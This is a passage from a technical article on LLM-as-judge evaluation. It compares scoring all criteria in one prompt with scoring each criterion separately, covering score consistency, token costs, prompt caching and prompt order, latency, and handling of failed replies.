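Removing the unrelated criteria would change the same share of scores as adding them, because both changes involve the same two prompts. No experiment seems to have measured the effect of removing one relevant criterion from an established list. The paper defines a comparison of smaller and larger lists that could show this effect, but gives no results for it.

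The changed verdicts were sometimes better. With GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as the reference, joint scoring raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 72.9% to 77.3% and Llama's from 70.2% to 72.6%, and slightly lowered it for the two larger Qwen models. The paper also trains models to reason about each criterion in a joint prompt as they would in a separate call. This raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts on ResearchQA from 77.4% to 91.4%. But on HealthBench, the trained model agreed less with GPT-4.1 in both formats, so more consistent scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

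### A test for a particular evaluator

These effects vary so much by judge and criterion that published figures can't predict them for a new setup. Anyone with a set of human-rated texts can measure them directly:

1. Choose about 200 texts that resemble the ones the evaluator will score, with human ratings on every criterion.
2. Write a joint prompt and a set of separate prompts with the same definitions, scales and instructions about reasoning. Use the same model version and temperature for both.
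3. Score every text twice in each format on the same day, alternating between formats. Turn off any cache of stored replies, since a stored reply would make the reruns look identical.
4. For each criterion, calculate the share of scores that changed between the two separate runs, and between the two joint runs.
5. Compare each separate run with each joint run, and average the four rates of change. Subtract the average of the two rerun rates to get the excess.
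6. For each criterion, calculate the shift in the average score and each format's agreement with the human ratings.
7. Resample the texts, keeping all of a text's scores together, to get an interval for every difference.

With 200 texts, a rate of change of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so small excesses aren't meaningful. Here is an invented set of results:

| Criterion | Separate rerun | Joint rerun | Across formats | Excess | Shift in average | Agreement with people, separate → joint |
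|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 12% | 10% | 13% | 2 | +0.02 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Consistency | 8% | 8% | 24% | 16 | −0.02 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
| Fluency | 14% | 16% | 30% | 15 | +0.25 | 0.35 → 0.36 |

Switching between joint and separate prompts changes hardly more coherence scores than a rerun does. For consistency, the joint prompt barely changes the average, but it changes many individual scores and lowers agreement with human ratings, so separate scoring is the better choice. For fluency, the joint prompt gives higher scores but matches human ratings about equally well, so either format works if all the scores being compared come from the same one.

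Reruns of a fixed prompt measure only the randomness in generating a reply. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that these reruns can't show whether the scores depend on how the instructions are worded. Testing that requires more runs with reworded definitions.

If scores vary a lot between the reruns, averaging several calls per text will help, but some texts need more calls than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that makes more calls for the texts whose scores vary most. It needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error in the average scores.

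### Why one time series needs one format

Suppose a team tracks the average quality of a chatbot's replies every week and switches from separate to joint scoring in week 10. If the average rises by 0.2 points that week, the team can't tell whether the chatbot improved or the scoring became more generous. Luna's average on the essays rose by 0.23 points although the essays hadn't changed.

Subtracting a constant from the new scores won't generally fix this. The shift differs between judges, as the essay offsets show, and it can differ between criteria and between good and bad texts. A constant that corrects the overall average could still leave cohesion scores too low and syntax scores too high. The switch can also change how many texts fall below a pass mark, or how strongly two criteria correlate, even if no average shifts.

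When the prompt format changes, the safest approach is to start a new series and rescore a sample of the old texts in the new format, so that the two series overlap. The same approach is safest when adding a criterion to a joint prompt, because the new criterion can change the scores for the existing ones. Rescoring a fixed set of texts at regular intervals also helps to detect changes in the model itself, such as those that probably affected DeepSeek's verdicts within eight days.

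## What the two formats cost in tokens, money and time

Separate scoring makes every round of scoring more expensive, including repeated calls and the rescoring of old texts. With four criteria, it takes four calls instead of one but usually costs less than four times as much, because the model writes a score and an explanation for every criterion in both formats. Providers charge several times more for each token the model writes (output) than for each token it reads (input).

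### A cost formula

Let $T$ be the length of the text in tokens, including any source material, and $P$ the length of the instructions that every prompt shares. Each criterion adds a definition of length $c$ and an output of length $o$, and there are $k$ criteria. If an output token costs $r$ times as much as an input token, the cost of scoring one text, in units of one input token, is

$$\text{separate: } k(T+P+c) + rko \qquad \text{joint: } T+P+kc + rko$$

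Take a text of 1,200 tokens, 300 tokens of shared instructions, 100 tokens per definition, 150 tokens of output per criterion, four criteria and an output price of five times the input price:

| Format | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 | 600 | 6,400 + 3,000 = 9,400 |
| Joint | 1,200 + 300 + 400 = 1,900 | 600 | 1,900 + 3,000 = 4,900 |

Separate scoring reads 3.4 times as many tokens but costs only 1.9 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on how much the judge writes and how long the text is:

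| Change to the example | Separate cost ÷ joint cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| 10 output tokens per criterion | 3.14 |
| 1,000 output tokens per criterion | 1.21 |
| Text of 10,000 tokens | 3.26 |
| Ten criteria | 2.35 |

Ten output tokens is realistic for a judge that gives only a score, and a thousand for a model that reasons at length before it answers. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), asking for the score before the explanation cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10. Adding criteria raises the ratio only up to a limit, 2.76 in this example, because each new criterion also adds its definition and output to the joint call.

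### The formula against real bills

Rao and Callison-Burch published the token counts and costs of their runs in both formats. Their texts had 4.9 criteria on average, so separate scoring took 5,003 requests and joint scoring 1,021. The number before each arrow is for separate scoring and the number after it is for joint scoring:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
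| Input tokens (millions) | 12.1 → 3.9 | 11.0 → 3.7 | 11.2 → 3.7 |
| Output tokens (millions) | 0.87 → 0.57 | 3.30 → 2.33 | 4.25 → 2.94 |
| Reasoning tokens within the output (millions) | 0.50 → 0.25 | 2.98 → 1.96 | 3.95 → 2.60 |
| Cost | $1.84 → $1.01 | $20.59 → $11.52 | $4.18 → $3.40 |
| Separate cost ÷ joint cost | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Gemini is the easiest model to check against the formula, because its output price was exactly five times its input price and no discounts for reused input were reported. Input cost $8.23 with separate scoring and $2.78 with joint scoring. If the output had stayed the same, as the formula assumes, separate scoring would have cost 1.36 times as much in total as joint scoring. The actual ratio was higher because Gemini produced 29% less output in the joint runs, and this reduction accounts for about 40% of the money saved.

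All of that reduction came from reasoning tokens, the working a model writes before its reply, which providers bill as output. Joint scoring cut them by about half for Luna and a third for Gemini and DeepSeek, while the rest of the output changed much less. Part of the saving therefore comes from less reasoning about each criterion. That could make a judge less accurate, although accuracy in this study was similar in most comparisons.

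The formula also assumes that both formats share the same instructions. In these runs the joint instructions were longer because they explained how to fill in a reply with many verdicts and, for some texts, how to handle two kinds of criteria. On average, a joint request had about 1.6 times as many input tokens as a separate one.

DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because OpenRouter's mix of providers changed, and the joint runs went to relatively expensive ones. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

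The ratio tended to rise with the number of criteria. For Gemini it was 1.33 on HealthBench, which had an average of two criteria per reply, and 2.47 on the FED conversations, which had ten. But the choice of model affected the cost far more than the format did. A thousand scores from separate prompts cost $0.37 with Luna and $4.11 with Gemini.

In other setups, token use grows almost in proportion to the number of calls. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a training method in which a judge compares every pair of answers in a group. Judging one criterion per call took 112 calls per group and 2.00 billion tokens over the whole training run, while judging all criteria together took 28 calls per group and 0.52 billion tokens. A call used about 2,300 to 2,400 tokens either way, so putting all the criteria into one call added little to its length. The model trained with separate judgements scored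 slightly higher, averaging 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 62.23 for the model trained with joint judgements.

### Prompt caching and the order of the prompt

With prompt caching, a provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts the same way. *Prefix Sharing Is a Sorting Problem* (2026) explains that the reuse stops at the first token that differs. Some software reuses only whole blocks of tokens. For example, *Fairway* (2026) reports that vLLM, a program for running models, stores the prompt in blocks of 16 tokens and stops reusing it at the first block that differs.

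Caching narrowed the cost gap between separate and joint scoring in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal input price for reused tokens, which made up 80% of Luna's input in the separate runs and 72% in the joint ones. Without this discount, separate scoring with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint scoring, instead of 1.82 times as much.

The discount could have been larger if the separate prompts had put the text before the criterion, because the cache would then have covered the text as well. Each prompt gave the instructions, then the criterion, then the text. Prompts for the same text therefore differed from the criterion onward, and the provider had to process the text again every time. On all but three of Luna's 5,003 separate requests, the cache covered only the opening instructions.

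In the worked example, suppose reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the first call for each text costs the full price, and storing a prompt is free:

| Order of the separate prompts | Input cost | Total cost | Compared with one joint call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, no cache | 6,400 | 9,400 | 1.92 |
| Instructions, criterion, text | 5,590 | 8,590 | 1.75 |
| Instructions, text, criterion | 2,350 | 5,350 | 1.09 |

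When the prompt puts the text before the criteria, separate scoring costs 9% more than joint scoring. The gap may be wider in practice. OpenAI charged 25% extra for storing Luna's input in the cache, and four calls sent at once may all cost full price because the cache doesn't contain the text yet.

The SummEval prompt in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) puts the criterion before the article and summary, while Saha and colleagues put it after the text. No published study appears to have measured how this order affects a judge's scores. It could affect them, because a model that processes a prompt from left to right can't use the criterion while it processes a text that comes first. For the same reason, the cache can reuse a text that comes first for any criterion.

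Research on long documents suggests that the order of the question and the text can affect answers, but not always in the same direction. In *LongReason* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the question came after the background text and struggled when it came before. In *MGAL* (2026), models filled in blanks in long documents and were more accurate on blanks near the instructions. But in *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did particularly well with the question first on texts of 64,000 tokens, though each test had only 25 questions. None of these studies tested quality scoring, and most summaries and dialogues are far shorter than the texts they used. Anyone who changes the order to save money should check whether the scores shift, as with a change of format.

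People who run their own models can also generate many answers side by side in one request, using a method described in *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026). Each answer can draw on the document and its own question but not on the other answers, so the criteria are still scored separately. This saves time because, even with a cache, separate requests each have to reread the stored text from memory for every token they generate. With CodeLlama-7B, documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and 64 to 256 questions per document, the method was 3.7 to 6 times as fast as ordinary separate requests, depending on the hardware. It was only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast on models with grouped-query attention, which stores less data per token. The gain would probably be smaller still with four criteria and a short text.

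### Waiting time

Separate calls can finish sooner than a joint call because they can run at the same time. In the worked example, the joint reply has 600 tokens and each separate reply has 150. At 100 tokens per second, the joint reply takes 6 seconds to write and the separate replies take 1.5 seconds when run together, plus the time to process the prompts in each case. The full set of separate scores is ready only when the slowest call finishes, so one delayed reply can remove much of the advantage.

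Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, tested this on answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. It is a small practitioner test, set up for 32 questions with two answers each. The judge scored six criteria from 1 to 10, with an analysis before each score. Parallel separate calls were about 38% faster at the median, but used far more tokens:

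| | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Median input tokens per answer | 2,751 | 807 |
| Median output tokens per answer | 1,270 | 518 |

As in Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, the judge wrote less per criterion in the joint format, here about 86 tokens instead of 212. If the separate analyses had been equally short, the separate calls would probably have been even faster. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, separate scoring costs about 2.7 times as much as joint scoring at these medians. Burleigh expected the separate scores to be at least as good but didn't measure their accuracy.

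The time advantage of separate scoring matters most when someone is waiting for the scores of a single text. In a large batch, providers limit how many requests can run at once, so the separate calls for one text take slots that other texts could use. With eight slots and the writing speeds above, joint scoring finishes eight texts every 6 seconds. Separate scoring finishes two texts every 1.5 seconds, which is the same rate, but it has more input to process. Pan and colleagues' warning that separate calls increase waiting time applies to calls that run one after another or compete for slots.

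Rao and Callison-Burch don't compare the speed of the two formats, because most of their separate runs sent more requests at a time than their joint runs did. In the joint runs on datasets with rating scales, the median time per text ranged across datasets from 4.0 to 6.6 seconds for Luna and from 6.5 to 30.1 seconds for DeepSeek. On whole conversations, DeepSeek took about 160 seconds or more for a tenth of the texts.

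### Failed replies

A joint reply that breaks off or never arrives can lose every score for a text, while a failed separate request loses one. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, nine of DeepSeek's separate requests failed, losing nine scores. Five of its joint requests failed, losing 24 scores, and two more scores were lost because one verdict was missing and another was duplicated. Luna and Gemini had no failures in these runs.

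If every call were equally likely to fail, both formats would lose the same share of scores, but separate scoring would spread the losses over more texts. With four criteria and a failure rate of 0.5%, about 2% of texts would lack a score under separate scoring, usually just one, while 0.5% would lack all four under joint scoring. However, joint replies are longer, so they are more likely to hit a length or time limit, and retrying a joint call means generating all the scores again.

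The reply format can limit the errors caused by a skipped criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's software labels each verdict with its criterion, so a missing verdict doesn't affect the others. *APTER* (2026) instead uses a joint prompt that requires an unlabelled list in the same order as the checklist, with exactly one result per item. If the judge skips the third item, every later verdict moves up one place, and software that doesn't count the results will assign those verdicts to the wrong items.

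Failures can also be recorded as real scores. Burleigh's code records a 0 when it can't find a score. It also limits each separate reply to 256 tokens, so a long analysis could use up the limit before the judge reaches the score. Rao and Callison-Burch's software recorded three of DeepSeek's failed requests as "unmet" verdicts. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a safer rule of marking unreadable verdicts as unreadable, so they never count as passes.

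### What the saving could buy

In the worked example without caching, separate scoring costs 9,400 and two joint runs cost 9,800, so scoring each criterion twice jointly costs only slightly more than scoring it once separately. If the second run uses the same prompt and the cache covers all of it, the two runs cost 8,090. Averaging the two joint scores halves the variance of independent random errors but doesn't remove any misjudgement that appears in both. A team that only needs a system's average score could instead use the budget for separate scoring to score 1.9 times as many texts jointly, once each, which would make the margin of error about 28% smaller.

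Other ways to spend the money look less promising. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran the judges with more reasoning, using separate prompts. This doubled Gemini's cost but raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna, an increase far larger than joint scoring saves. It was 2.1 points more accurate overall, but only 0.5 points more accurate when the essays were excluded.

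No published study appears to compare joint and separate scoring at equal cost. *MatrixReward* reports cost alongside results but doesn't spend the saving from joint scoring on more joint judgements. Saha and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of calls between texts, but each of their prompts contains only one criterion. A fair test would give both formats the same budget and compare their agreement with human ratings. For example, it could compare one set of separate scores with the average of two joint runs. It should use the cheapest sensible prompt order for each format, because caching the text can shrink the saving until it no longer pays for a second joint run.
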